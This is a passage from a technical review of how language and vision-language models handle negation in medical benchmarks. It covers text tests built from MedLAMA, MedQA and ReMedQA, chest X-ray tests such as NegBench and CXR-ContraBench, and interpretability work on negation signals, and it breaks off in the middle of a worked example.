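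Zhou and colleagues took their facts from two databases. MedLAMA links diseases to genes, cells, drugs and other diseases, while DiseK lists the symptoms, affected body sites, drugs and surgical procedures for 1,000 common diseases. They tested 12 models, most of them on about 34,000 true and false pairings from MedLAMA and 6,300 from DiseK. Before each item, the model saw five solved examples of the same kind of statement, so negated items followed negated examples. It then answered "true" or "false" without reasoning step by step.

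The next table gives average accuracy on MedLAMA, in points above the chance level of 50%, as the researchers added more kinds of statement.

| Statements in the average | GPT-4o | Llama3-70B | Llama3-8B | Llama2-70B | Vicuna-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 36.0 | 33.0 | 24.1 | 28.2 | 22.1 |
| Original and reversed | 34.3 | 31.8 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| The same two and their negations | 33.6 | 28.6 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 8.2 |
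| All eight | 31.7 | 26.9 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 7.5 |

Reversing a statement made little difference, while adding negations lowered every score. The third row understates the effect of negation because it mixes negated statements with affirmative ones. Zhou and colleagues describe the rows as cumulative but don't say how many statements each average covers. The last row matches their overall scores for all eight statements, so the third row presumably averages four statements, two of them negated.

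If so, Llama3-70B's scores on the two negated statements must average 2 × 28.6 − 31.8 = 25.4, because its scores average 31.8 on the two affirmative statements and 28.6 on all four. Its accuracy is therefore 81.8% on the affirmative statements and 75.4% on the negated ones. This drop of 6.4 points is twice the 3.2-point difference between the averages in the table.

The next table does the same for the other models. The last column uses the earlier formula to estimate how often each model ignored the negation.

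| Model | Affirmative | Negated | Estimated share of negations ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 82.9% | 2% |
| Llama3-70B | 81.8% | 75.4% | 10% |
| Llama3-8B | 73.3% | 63.7% | 21% |
| Llama2-70B | 77.4% | 54.2% | 42% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.8% | 44.6% | 62% |

Llama2-70B did better than Llama3-8B on the affirmative statements but much worse on the negated ones, so knowing more medicine did not prevent errors on negation. Its 54.2% is hard to interpret because half the pairings are false, so a model that answered "false" to every negated statement would score 50% without ignoring any negations. Vicuna-7B's 44.6% is better evidence of ignored negations, because neither guessing nor always giving the same answer would put a model that far below 50% on so many statements. GPT-4o's drop of 1.4 points is too small to mean much, since Zhou and colleagues tested it on only 200 pairings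 from each database to save money.

#### The closest match to a minimal pair

Many of the MedLAMA templates do more than add a negation. For example, "might treat" becomes "is not able to treat", and "may have" becomes "does not have". The original DiseK statements are much cleaner, since negating "is a common symptom of" only adds "not".

Zhou and colleagues also report scores for these DiseK statements with only their own negations added. If the scores are averaged the same way, GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 79.3% to 72.3% when the statement is negated, Llama3-70B's from 77.8% to 66.8%, and Llama3-8B's from 68.9% to 52.9%, barely above chance. For the two strongest models, these drops are larger than on MedLAMA, so MedLAMA's looser templates don't seem to have exaggerated the problem.

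Even these are not strict minimal pairs, because Llama3-70B reworded every statement before the test. Its prompt said to keep the sentence structure, but the wording could still differ between the two statements in a pair. The rewording also made the test somewhat harder. Llama3-70B's own overall score on DiseK was 20.9 points above chance with the rewording and 24.0 without it.

#### Wrong labels and missing knowledge

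The last pair in the influenza table has the wrong labels. A fever doesn't make influenza very likely, because many illnesses cause fever. A doctor would call the affirmative statement false and the negated one true, and be marked wrong on both. The templates for affected body sites have the same fault. It doesn't affect the calculations above, because statements about patients enter the averages only when all eight forms are included, but it makes the overall DiseK scores harder to trust.

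Some models also lacked the medical knowledge that a test of negation depends on. If a model can't identify which drugs treat a disease, its answers to negated statements about those drugs are almost no evidence of how it handles "not". On DiseK's drug facts, the 12 models averaged only 4.8 points above chance across all eight statements, compared with 21.2 for affected body sites, and Llama2-70B was 0.1 points above chance.

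A training experiment suggests that missing knowledge was only part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on all eight versions of 200 facts and tested it on 200 others. Its performance improved by about 20% on every kind of statement. The training could hardly have taught it the test facts, so it probably got better at handling the statements. It may also have learned habits that help only on this test, such as reproducing any errors in the labels.

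### Inverted exam questions and the 60% failure rate

The strict MedQA test described earlier, in which the model must name every option except the original answer, produced much larger effects. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran it on 16 models as part of a wider audit. For each model, they took 100 questions it had answered correctly and altered them in six ways. Models failed most often when the question was inverted, on 60% of the questions on average. Pan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on "surface-level pattern matching" rather than meaning.

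#### What counted as a failure

MedQA questions often have five options. In those cases, the model had to choose exactly four to get any credit, but the prompt did not specify how many to choose. The model had to reply with letters only.

Pan and colleagues print several failures on inverted questions. They note that the model's list was incomplete in three of them, and all three lists left out the original answer. In one, a man has pain in his right side and a swollen right ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney. The question asks which options "is/are not the most likely underlying cause(s)". DeepSeek-R1 named three of the four correct options. It left out an enlarged prostate and an aneurysm in the pelvis, both of which can block the flow of urine. It may have missed the fourth correct option because that cause was also plausible, but it did not repeat its answer to the original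 question.

In another question, Claude Sonnet 4 read about a man who stands up while a doctor listens to his heart. Asked "Which of the following changes would not occur with this maneuver?", it named one change, but the answer key required four. The question looks like an ordinary exam question with a single answer, so the model may have understood "not" and stopped after finding one option that fitted.

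Three examples are too few to show how common such failures were, but such failures could account for the whole result. Suppose a model always takes the "not" into account and never names the original answer, but omits each of the four wrong options one time in five. If the omissions are independent, it gives the full list 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time and fails on 59% of the questions. A model that ignored the negation 59% of the time and otherwise answered correctly would get the same score. The 60% is therefore weak evidence of surface pattern matching unless the researchers also report how often models repeated the original answer.

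A faulty answer key is a less likely explanation. Two physicians who did not know how the models had answered reviewed 100 of the inverted questions and judged 96 of them valid.

#### The instruction that several answers could be right

Pan and colleagues first replaced MedQA's usual instruction that only one option can be correct with one saying that several can be. This change alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80%. The scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 fell by over 35%.

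The researchers say they chose the 100 questions from a first round with unmodified questions, then used the new instruction in all later tests. Some models would therefore have failed many of the chosen questions even without the inversion.

The closest thing to a control is another of the six alterations, which inserts an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about a cousin's lucky number, and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Models that were also given the new instruction failed on 19% of these questions. Inversion added roughly 40 points to the failure rate. This increase combines the effects of two difficulties, handling the negation and naming four options instead of one.

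#### Five attempts to make a model fail

In the audit's main result, a median of 94% of correct answers failed under an adaptive attack. A program based on o3 picks an alteration, reads the model's answer and, if the answer is still correct, tries a different alteration or a combination. The program has up to five rounds, and one wrong answer in any round counts as a failure.

More attempts produce more failures. If a model had a 43% chance of failing in each round, independently of the others, it would fail at least once in five rounds 94% of the time. The 94% is an estimate of how often a persistent attacker can find a weakness, not of how often a model would get ordinary questions wrong.

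The 60% for inversion comes from a separate breakdown by type of alteration. Pan and colleagues link the five rounds to the 94% but don't say whether the 60% also allows repeated attempts. If it does, the failure rate for a single inverted question would be lower than 60%.

Under the adaptive attack, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 69% of its questions and o3 on 77%, while Gemma-3 and Llama-4-Scout failed on all 100. Some of the weaker models often failed in the first round, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 lasted more than three rounds on average before failing.

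Pan and colleagues intend inversion as a stress test of a model's reasoning. They rate its clinical plausibility as low, since doctors rarely need a list of everything that is not the best treatment.

### Asking for the three incorrect options

In ReMedQA, Cocchieri and colleagues removed much of the uncertainty about how many options to name by stating the number in the instruction. One of the seven versions of each question leaves the question itself unchanged but tells the model to name "the three incorrect options". Every question has four options, so the answer key is again every option except the original answer.

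Random guessing would score 25% on both versions, so the two scores can be compared directly. The table shows each score averaged over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam benchmark.

| Model | Choose the correct option | Choose the three incorrect options | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 90.1% | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 86.0% | 1.1 |
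| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3% | 80.5% | 1.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 82.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.4% | 73.8% | 8.6 |
| MediPhi-3.8B | 62.6% | 47.2% | 15.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 39.6% | 16.0 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 65.4% | 47.5% | 17.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.2% | 42.3% | 21.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.6% | 40.7% | 23.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.6% | 31.2% | 34.4 |

The five larger models lost less than 9 points each, and the six small ones lost 15 to 34. Llama-3-8B's score fell by 34.4 points from 65.6%, so it must have failed the negated version of at least half the questions it could answer in the ordinary version. On MMLU's professional medicine questions, its score fell from 75.6% to 28.0%, close to chance. The scores don't show whether it listed the correct option as incorrect, gave a list of the wrong length or made some other mistake.

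All the models could reason before answering. The first four in the table do so by default, though Cocchieri and colleagues limited how much reasoning GPT-5-mini and Gemini did, to save money. They told the others to think step by step. A model can therefore solve the ordinary question first and then list the remaining letters. This resembles the two steps in the worked examples that helped on NeQA, and the stronger models carried them out reliably.

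#### A possible mix-up in the tables

The results for the three OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini and the two GPT-OSS models) need some caution. Cocchieri and colleagues also tested a version that changed only the option labels, from A–D to I–IV. The other eight models scored within about a point of their ordinary results, but the OpenAI models lost between 5 and 10 points. They appear to have scored lower with the Roman numerals than when they had to choose the incorrect options.

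These models may really have had trouble with the numerals. But an accidental swap of the two rows of results for the OpenAI models would also explain the pattern. Swapping the rows back would make these results more like the other models' and lower GPT-5-mini's score for choosing the incorrect options from 90.1% to 80.8%. Its drop would still be under 10 points, far smaller than those of the small models.

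#### Passing without seeing the question

Models can sometimes name the incorrect options without seeing the question, so doing this correctly doesn't prove that they understood it. Cocchieri and colleagues showed three of the stronger models only the options, told them that they had been trained on the dataset, and asked them to recall the answer or guess. On MedQA, the models still named the three incorrect options 36 to 42% of the time, well above the chance level of 25%. They found the correct option only slightly more often, 39 to 44% of the time.

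In one example, the question hidden from GPT-5-mini described a four-year-old boy who developed weak legs after a stomach illness. One option was raised protein in the fluid around the brain and spine with a normal cell count. GPT-5-mini identified this as a classic sign of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can follow an infection. It treated this option as correct and listed the other three, which was the right answer, even though it had not seen the description of the boy.

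A model that finds the correct option through a shortcut can therefore also pass the inverted version, as long as it follows the new instruction. Passing shows that the model can reverse its answer, but it may have found that answer without using the question.

#### Exam questions that were already negative

ReMedQA is less informative about questions that exam writers themselves phrased negatively, such as the MedMCQA question about which artery is not a branch of the external carotid. Cocchieri and colleagues needed an open-ended version of every question, so they removed those that could not be understood without their answer options, including questions that depend on exclusion terms.

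This filter left about 3,000 of MedMCQA's 4,183 questions, from which the researchers sampled 1,000. They also removed questions for other reasons, so the proportion removed, about a quarter, can't be used to estimate how many were negative. To measure how a model handles negative questions, a tester needs to score them separately in the full dataset, where they have no affirmative versions for comparison.

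### Whether medical training helps

Medical training seems to help some models with negation, but Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that it doesn't make models more reliable overall. They base this conclusion on all seven versions of each question, including one that replaces the correct answer with "None of the provided options." The medical models did especially badly on that version.

When asked for the incorrect options, each of the three medical models in ReMedQA outscored the general model it was built from. Llama3-Med42-8B scored 47.5% and Llama-3-8B scored 31.2%, although their scores on the ordinary questions were almost identical. MediPhi also beat Phi-3.5-mini, despite scoring slightly lower on the ordinary questions. MedGemma beat Gemma by only about one percentage point, and its score fell more than Gemma's from the ordinary questions to the inverted ones.

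The scores Zhou and colleagues report follow a similar pattern. Med42-70B is a medical version of Llama2-70B, and the two models scored about the same on MedLAMA's affirmative statements, at 77.9% and 77.4%. By the same calculation as before, Med42 scored 65.9% on the negated statements and Llama2-70B scored 54.2%. Meditron-70B, another medical model built on Llama2-70B, scored only 56.2%.

Medical training may explain little of the gains. Med42 was also trained to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer, which could help it handle unusual questions on any subject. A fair test would compare it with a model given the same amount of instruction training without the medical content.

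### How far the three tests agree

The three tests change different things along with the negation.

| Test | What changes besides the negation | Answer key for the changed version | Reasoning before the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Some templates change other words, and a model rewords each statement | The opposite label | No |
| Pan and colleagues | The instruction allows several answers, and the model must name more options | Every option except the original answer, with the number not stated | Only in models that do so by default |
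| Cocchieri and colleagues | The question stays the same, but the instruction asks for three options instead of one | The three incorrect options | Yes |

None of these tests uses strict minimal pairs. The original DiseK statements and their negations come closest, and they give the best evidence that negation itself caused errors. GPT-4o and Llama3-70B lost 7 and 11 points, respectively, in this comparison when they had to answer immediately.

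The other two tests measure more broadly whether a model can reject all the wrong options. Pan and colleagues found a 60% failure rate, while Cocchieri and colleagues found a drop of less than 10 points for every large model. These results aren't directly comparable, because Pan and colleagues count only questions that a model had already answered correctly, don't state how many options to name and allow no written explanation. Cocchieri and colleagues score all the questions, state the number and let every model reason first. The two studies also used mostly different models, so it isn't possible to say how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

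One test would be to give the same model the same inverted questions with and without the words "choose three", and with reasoning on and off. If stating the number removes most of the failures, the model had understood the "not" but failed to infer how many options to list. If the model still names the original answer, the negation is more likely the problem.

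## Results on medical images

Whether "There is no pneumonia" is true depends on the X-ray, unlike "Amoxicillin can treat strep throat", which is true whoever the patient is. A tester can therefore keep the wording and change the picture, so a model can't pass by recalling a stored answer. The picture also adds another way to fail, because a model that wrongly answers "no pneumonia" may have mishandled the words or failed to recognise the pneumonia.

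Negation is also much more common in radiology reports than in ordinary photo captions, which rarely mention what is missing. Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, compare a radiology report to a checklist of dozens of findings, many of them negative. If training on such reports doesn't account for the "no", a model learns from the sentence "No pleural effusion" that the scan shows a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

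### Matching captions and generating answers

Researchers have tested two kinds of model. One kind, caption-matching models such as OpenAI's CLIP, turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar the lists are. These models don't generate text, so a tester gives them several captions and takes the best match as the answer. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) explains that the chest X-ray model CheXzero diagnoses diseases by comparing the image with a positive and a negative description of each one.

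Answer-generating models, such as GPT-4o and Google's MedGemma, combine an image encoder with a language model to produce written answers to questions about a picture.

### NegBench and the caption-matching models

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a set of about 79,000 test items based on photographs, videos and chest X-rays. The X-rays come from CheXpert, a large public collection. Models chose the better of two captions in a control task and a negation task, each with 690 items.

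| Task | First caption | Second caption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | This image shows Lung Opacity | This image shows Atelectasis |
| Negation | This image shows Lung Opacity | This image does not show Lung Opacity |

Lung opacity is an area that looks whiter than it should, and atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung. BioMedCLIP, a general biomedical model, performed 15.8% lower on the negation task than on the control task, and CONCH performed 33.2% lower. CONCH was built for pathology, the study of tissue samples, so its larger drop is weak evidence about X-ray models. The tasks also differ in more than negation. In the control task, the model picks which of two findings an image shows, while in the negation task it decides whether the image shows one finding at all, which may be harder even for a model that understands negation.

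To see why these models fail, Alhamoud and colleagues took 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentence patterns, filled them with the same object and compared the embeddings. In CLIP, the two groups overlapped. If "has pneumonia" and "does not have pneumonia" had the same embedding, every X-ray would match both equally well. When the embeddings are very close, the model's choice depends on a small difference that may have little to do with the image. Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training captions, which seldom contain explicit negation, so a model can match captions to pictures by their nouns alone.

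Durugöl and colleagues measured the same closeness in a text-only embedding model. The median similarity was 0.84 between a finding and its negation but 0.55 between two different findings, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. "Effusion" would typically be closer to "no effusion" than to "nodule". They solved the problem by removing the negation from the text. A language model converts each report sentence into the name of a finding and a status (present, absent or uncertain), and the status determines whether training pulls the scan towards that name or away from it.

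When choosing among four captions for a photograph, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negated. Many of its wrong choices were negated captions about something clearly visible. For example, given a photograph of a person, a model that ignores "no" may prefer "There is no person" to "There is no fork", because "person" matches the picture.

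Larger versions of CLIP did no better. LLaVA, an answer-generating model, did much better on the photographs, although its image encoder is a version of CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that this is because its language model was trained on many more negated sentences. Answer-generating models therefore need separate tests.

### NegVQA, a test with general images

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 answer-generating models on 7,379 questions about photographs, charts, diagrams and scanned text. Its design follows NeQA, with two options per question. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 points when the questions were negated. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and their errors were mostly due to a lack of specialist knowledge.

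The smallest Molmo model, with 1 billion parameters, got 80.7% of the original questions right and 32.2% of the negated ones, well below chance. By the earlier formula, it ignored about 79% of the negations. The largest Molmo, with 72 billion parameters, scored highest on the negated questions, at 74.5%, and ignored about 17% of the negations. The models had to answer with a letter straight away.

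### Choosing "No X" when X is present

*CXR-ContraBench* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked models which finding "is present on this chest X-ray study". The question itself contains no negation. The three options were a finding that is present, the same finding with "No" in front of it, and another finding. For an X-ray with consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung, the options might be "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis".

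The table gives results for 235 questions based on CheXpert. Random guessing would choose each option a third of the time.

| Model | Correct | Chose "No X" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Med | 74.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 10.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.6% | 11.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 51.9% | 44.7% |
| CheXagent | 37.9% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 31.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.2% | 65.1% |

The two lowest-scoring models, MedGemma 4B and Qwen, chose the negated option about twice as often as random guessing would. On a larger set of 135,754 questions, one chose it 63% of the time and the other 65%. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the rate on the smaller set to 52% for MedGemma 4B and 24% for Qwen.

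The "No X" column is more trustworthy than the accuracy column. Fang and colleagues describe the third option as "another positive finding", which probably means that the X-ray showed that finding too. If so, a model that chose the third option was marked wrong for a true answer. Only 82 of the 200 available studies were usable, and they supplied nearly three questions each, which fits a requirement that every study show at least two findings.

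As a control, Fang and colleagues replaced the two wrong options with non-negated findings that were absent from the image. On the 210 questions that allowed this, accuracy rose from 30% to 57% for MedGemma 4B, from 30% to 46% for Qwen and from 51% to 61% for MedGemma 27B. The negated option evidently caused some of these three models' errors, but they were also poor at recognising the findings. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62% to 46%. Fang and colleagues suggest that it may have used the negated option as a clue, since a finding that appears twice among three options is likely to be the one that matters.

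#### Four other ways to write "No X"

The effect does not require the word "No". Fang and colleagues rewrote the negated option in four ways and gave the same 235 questions to two of the models.

| Negated option | MedGemma 4B chose it | Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No X | 65% | 65% |
| Absence of X | 76% | 60% |
| X is not present | 53% | 80% |
| No evidence of X | 91% | 71% |
| Clear of X | 91% | 56% |

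Both models chose every version more often than they would have by guessing, but each chose a different wording most often. A test with a single wording could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

The order of the options also affects accuracy. In a related test that asked which finding was absent, the correct answer was always in the same position, and shuffling the options raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy from 24% to 47%. Position may therefore contribute to the results on present findings, but it can't explain why the rate changes when only the wording changes.

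A more basic problem is that when a question asks which finding is absent, "Edema" is scored as correct and "No edema" as wrong, although "No edema" is a true statement about the image and a natural reply. GPT-4o scored 2% on these questions, but 57% with an added instruction about how to treat negated options, so many of its errors probably came from misunderstanding the form of the answer.

#### A correction that never looks at the image

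Fang and colleagues also wrote a program that corrects a model's answer. It acts only if exactly one option is negated, the model chose that option, the question clearly asks about presence or absence, and one other option names the same finding without the negation. It then changes the answer to that other option. This raised MedGemma 4B from 31.5% to 96.6% and Qwen from 30.2% to 95.3%.

These gains follow from how the test is built. In every question about a present finding, "X" is right and "No X" is wrong, so a model that always chose "No X" would score 100% after correction. MedGemma's results show the same effect. With the wording "No evidence of X", its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 99.2% after correction, higher than its corrected accuracy with the wording that had misled it less. On an X-ray without consolidation, the same correction would turn a true "No consolidation" into a false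 "Consolidation". Fang and colleagues warn that the gains do not prove a model is ready for clinical use.

### Attraction to a negated option is a different fault

MedGemma 4B chose "No consolidation" over "Consolidation" for every X-ray in the set that showed consolidation. A model that ignored "no" would treat the two options as the same and would not favor the negated one, so the "No" clearly affected MedGemma's choices, but it pushed them toward the wrong answer.

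The two faults also lead to different mistakes. A model that reads "no effusion" as "effusion" reports a disease the patient doesn't have, while a model that tends to choose the option "No effusion" misses a disease the patient has. Negating the question reveals the first fault, but revealing the second requires adding a negated answer option and leaving the question unchanged.

A model could also choose "No X" because it doesn't recognise X. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked plain yes/no questions, without a "No X" option, such as "Is there evidence of pneumothorax on this chest X-ray?" (A pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung, which makes the lung collapse.) Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered "no" for all 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax and all 432 without one.

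Two of the models appear in both studies, so readers can compare how often each reported a finding when asked directly with how often it chose "No X" from a list. The X-rays come from different collections, and all show the finding.

| Finding | MedGemma 4B: answered yes | MedGemma 4B: chose "No X" | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: answered yes | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: chose "No X" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis | 95% | 11% | 2% | 58% |
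| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 74% | 80% | 29% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 79% | 82% | 0% | 77% |

Qwen hardly ever reported an effusion or atelectasis even when asked directly, so its choice of "No X" may be the same answer in another format. MedGemma reported most effusions and enlarged hearts when asked directly, but usually chose "No X" when it was an option, so a bias toward the negated option is a better explanation for its errors. However, some of its yes answers may come from a bias toward answering yes, since it also reported atelectasis in 68% of X-rays without it.

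### Saying the same thing without "no"

None of these tests compares a negated description with an affirmative one that means the same thing. Medicine often allows this comparison, because doctors have ordinary phrases for a healthy state. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, used such phrases to build MedNeg-Bench from 6,965 chest X-ray studies labeled with which findings are present or absent.

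For each imaging study, the researchers picked three findings and made four combinations of "present" and "absent", one of them correct. GPT-5.1 turned these into report-style options with negations such as "no", "without" and "free of". It then rewrote them, replacing every negation with a phrase two radiologists had helped choose.

| Negated | Affirmative |
| --- | --- |
| No cardiomegaly | Normal heart size |
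| No pleural effusion | Sharp costophrenic angles (the corners between the diaphragm and the ribs) |
| No pneumothorax | Fully expanded lungs |
| No pneumonia | Aerated alveoli (air-filled sacs in the lung) |

All seven medical caption-matching models that Abbasi and colleagues tested did worse on the negated version. A model that only matches words would do worse there, because all four negated options name the same three findings. Each rewritten option names only the findings it says are present, so the words alone help tell the options apart.

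The affirmative and negated phrases are not exactly equivalent. "Fully expanded lungs" rules out atelectasis as well as a pneumothorax, so an answer option can contradict itself. If anything, that should make the affirmative version harder, so it can't easily explain why models did better on it.

#### Training aimed at negation

High scores after training can be misleading. After Fang and colleagues trained MedGemma 4B and Qwen on 4,000 questions in the format of their test, both models scored 100%. Fang and colleagues point out that a model could achieve this by avoiding options that begin with "No" whenever the question asks what is present.

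Abbasi and colleagues trained on more varied material, about 989,000 pairs of X-rays and captions. Each false caption changes one detail of a true one, either the presence, location or severity of the finding. Their method, NAST, estimates how much each layer of CLIP's text encoder contributes to handling negation, then makes the largest adjustments to the layers that contribute most.

Before training, CLIP's accuracy on MedNeg-Bench was 15.4 points lower for negated options than for affirmative ones. Training reduced the gap to 2.8 points, and Abbasi and colleagues report that it narrowed because the negated scores rose. The training data probably mattered more than NAST's special treatment of layers. On a test in the training format, where CLIP started at 24.6%, an earlier negation-training method reached 52.1% with a subset of the data, and NAST reached 54.3% with the same subset.

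The gain carried over to some negation outside the training format. MedNeg-Bench uses different patients, and its options combine three findings in one sentence. In a second check, the model was given expert-labelled CheXpert X-rays and chose between "There is" and "There is no" followed by the name of a condition. Its accuracy rose from 58.3% to 63.7%, a modest gain on a task where guessing scores 50%. This format is also close to the training captions, one of which reads "There is no pulmonary edema."

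Accuracy also rose on captions without negation, from 46.2% to 59.8%, so part of the improvement came from the model getting better at matching X-rays with medical language in general. Abbasi and colleagues trained only caption-matching models and used only chest X-rays, so their results don't show whether the method would help an answer-generating model such as MedGemma or work on other kinds of scan.

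## What happens inside a model when a question is negated

A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" has usually processed the "not". In the open models researchers have examined, the negation changes the model's internal numbers even when the answer stays the same, but often too weakly to displace the familiar answer.

A language model splits a question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and simpler units called neurons then adjust each token's numbers. The model computes the first word of its answer from the numbers for the last token, so a "not" in the middle of the question can affect that word only if attention heads carry information about it to the last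 token.

### Swapping numbers between two questions

Researchers use activation patching to find out which of these components carry that influence. They run the model on the original and the negated question and save the internal numbers from both runs. They then repeat the negated run, but replace one component's numbers with those from the original run. If the model goes back to answering "Madrid", that component carried some of the negation's effect.

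Yoon and colleagues used this method on Gemma 3 12B and three of the other open models they tested. They kept only the cases where the model had correctly moved to another answer of the right kind, such as "Paris". They scored each swap by how far it pushed the model's preference between the two answers back towards its preference on the original question, with 100% meaning that the swap fully restored the original preference.

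| Route in Gemma 3 12B | Layers with the largest effect | Effect of swapping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| From "the capital of" to the end of the question | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From "Spain" to the end of the question | 28–31 | 15.6% |

The direct route from "not" to the end had an effect of only 1.3%. The negation seems to alter the model's representation of "the capital of" first, and later layers pass on the altered version. Each row comes from a separate experiment and the routes can overlap, so the table doesn't prove that the steps form a single chain.

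### A similar change for every question

By the end of a question, negation has changed the model's internal representation in much the same way whatever the topic. Yoon and colleagues took the vector for the last token of each negated question and subtracted the corresponding vector for the original question. The differences pointed in nearly the same direction for questions about capitals, occupations and shirt colours, with an average similarity of 0.853 to their mean, where 1 is a perfect match. A change shared by all these questions can't specify an answer such as "Paris", so later layers must determine the particular alternative.

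The researchers call this shared change the negation signal. When they subtracted it from negated questions, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The next table gives the results for all four models, with the signal subtracted once at a fixed layer in each.

| Model | Original answer before removal | Original answer after removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
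| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |

The middle column should be zero, since the model had changed its answer in every selected case, but reruns probably didn't always reproduce the first answers. Removing the signal had a large effect in the two Gemma models, a modest one in Qwen and none in Llama. The layer was a poor choice for Llama, but a follow-up at a better layer still restored the original answer in only 21.3% of cases. The evidence for a single negation signal therefore comes mainly from the Gemma models.

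### Suppressing one answer and promoting another

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the components that respond to the signal. Some attention heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the model's recall of "Madrid". Others take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons make particular cities, such as Paris, more likely answers.

To check that these components matter, the researchers reset five attention heads and 256 neurons to their values from the original question. Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 56.3% of cases. Its preference moved 35.2% of the way back, compared with 2.2% when they reset randomly chosen components.

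The components' roles are less distinct than that description suggests. One head attends far less to "Spain" when the question is negated, but restoring the information it had taken from that word changed the preference by only 0.8%. The neurons that favour an alternative also contribute much of the suppression of the original answer. Doubling the changes that negation makes to those neurons typically reduced the probability of the original answer by a factor of nearly 4,000, and also made the alternative about three times less likely.

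The neurons tend to favour the same few candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was. The model weakens "Madrid" and falls back on one of these candidates, but it doesn't seem to use "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues contrast this with accounts in which people first understand the positive statement and then rule it out. However, they didn't test people, and they acknowledge later research suggesting that people don't always take these steps in order.

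### Why the original answer survives

On this account, a model can repeat its original answer when a question is negated, either because it doesn't suppress a confident answer enough or because the original answer is also its usual alternative.

The behavior of the head that attends to "Spain" gives some support to the idea of weak suppression. When Gemma 3 12B changed its answer, negation had reduced the head's attention to such words from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model mistakenly repeated its answer, negation had reduced it only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

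Yoon and colleagues also tried to correct failures by strengthening suppression. They took 606 negated questions on which Gemma 3 12B had repeated a correct answer, blocked the information that five heads still took from words like "Spain", and doubled the negation's effect on the 256 neurons. The model still repeated its answer on 57.6% of the questions. In the other three models, the figure was between 54.3% and 66.7%. Strengthening random components had much less effect, so weak suppression probably explains some of the failures. But most of the repeated answers didn't change, and the measure counts any new answer as a change, even a nonsensical one.

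There is weaker evidence that models repeat confident answers because they recall them more strongly. If that were the reason, the heads that read "Spain" should support "Madrid" more when models fail than when they succeed. Yoon and colleagues found no clear difference in three of the models and less support during failures in Gemma 3 4B. Nobody has yet explained why confident answers are harder to negate.

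In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou and colleagues argue that the errors come from other components: attention heads in the middle and later layers that promote the familiar answer whether or not the prompt contains a negation. To test this, they stopped the heads above a certain layer from attending to the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models they tested, including from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. They picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts, which exaggerates the gain, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

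Zhou and colleagues also found that the model constructs an opposite more than it suppresses the negated concept. After "not gas", the attention heads in the middle layers promote "solid". Another model judged that the promoted words included some that fitted the negated phrase in over 80% of prompts, but that the suppressed words included some related to the original concept in only about 30%. The results may differ from Yoon's because "not a gas" leaves few possibilities, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves nearly every city in the world.

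A component's role can also depend on the test. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), switching off certain attention heads made a small, older model less sensitive to negation on one set of sentences and more sensitive on another.

### Training a model to change its answer

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. ALiT measures how negation changes these scores and exaggerates the change until another answer wins:

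target scores = original scores + *β* × (negated scores − original scores)

The multiplier *β* is the smallest number, from 1 up to a limit of 20, that puts some other answer as far ahead as the original answer used to be. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Madrid | Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
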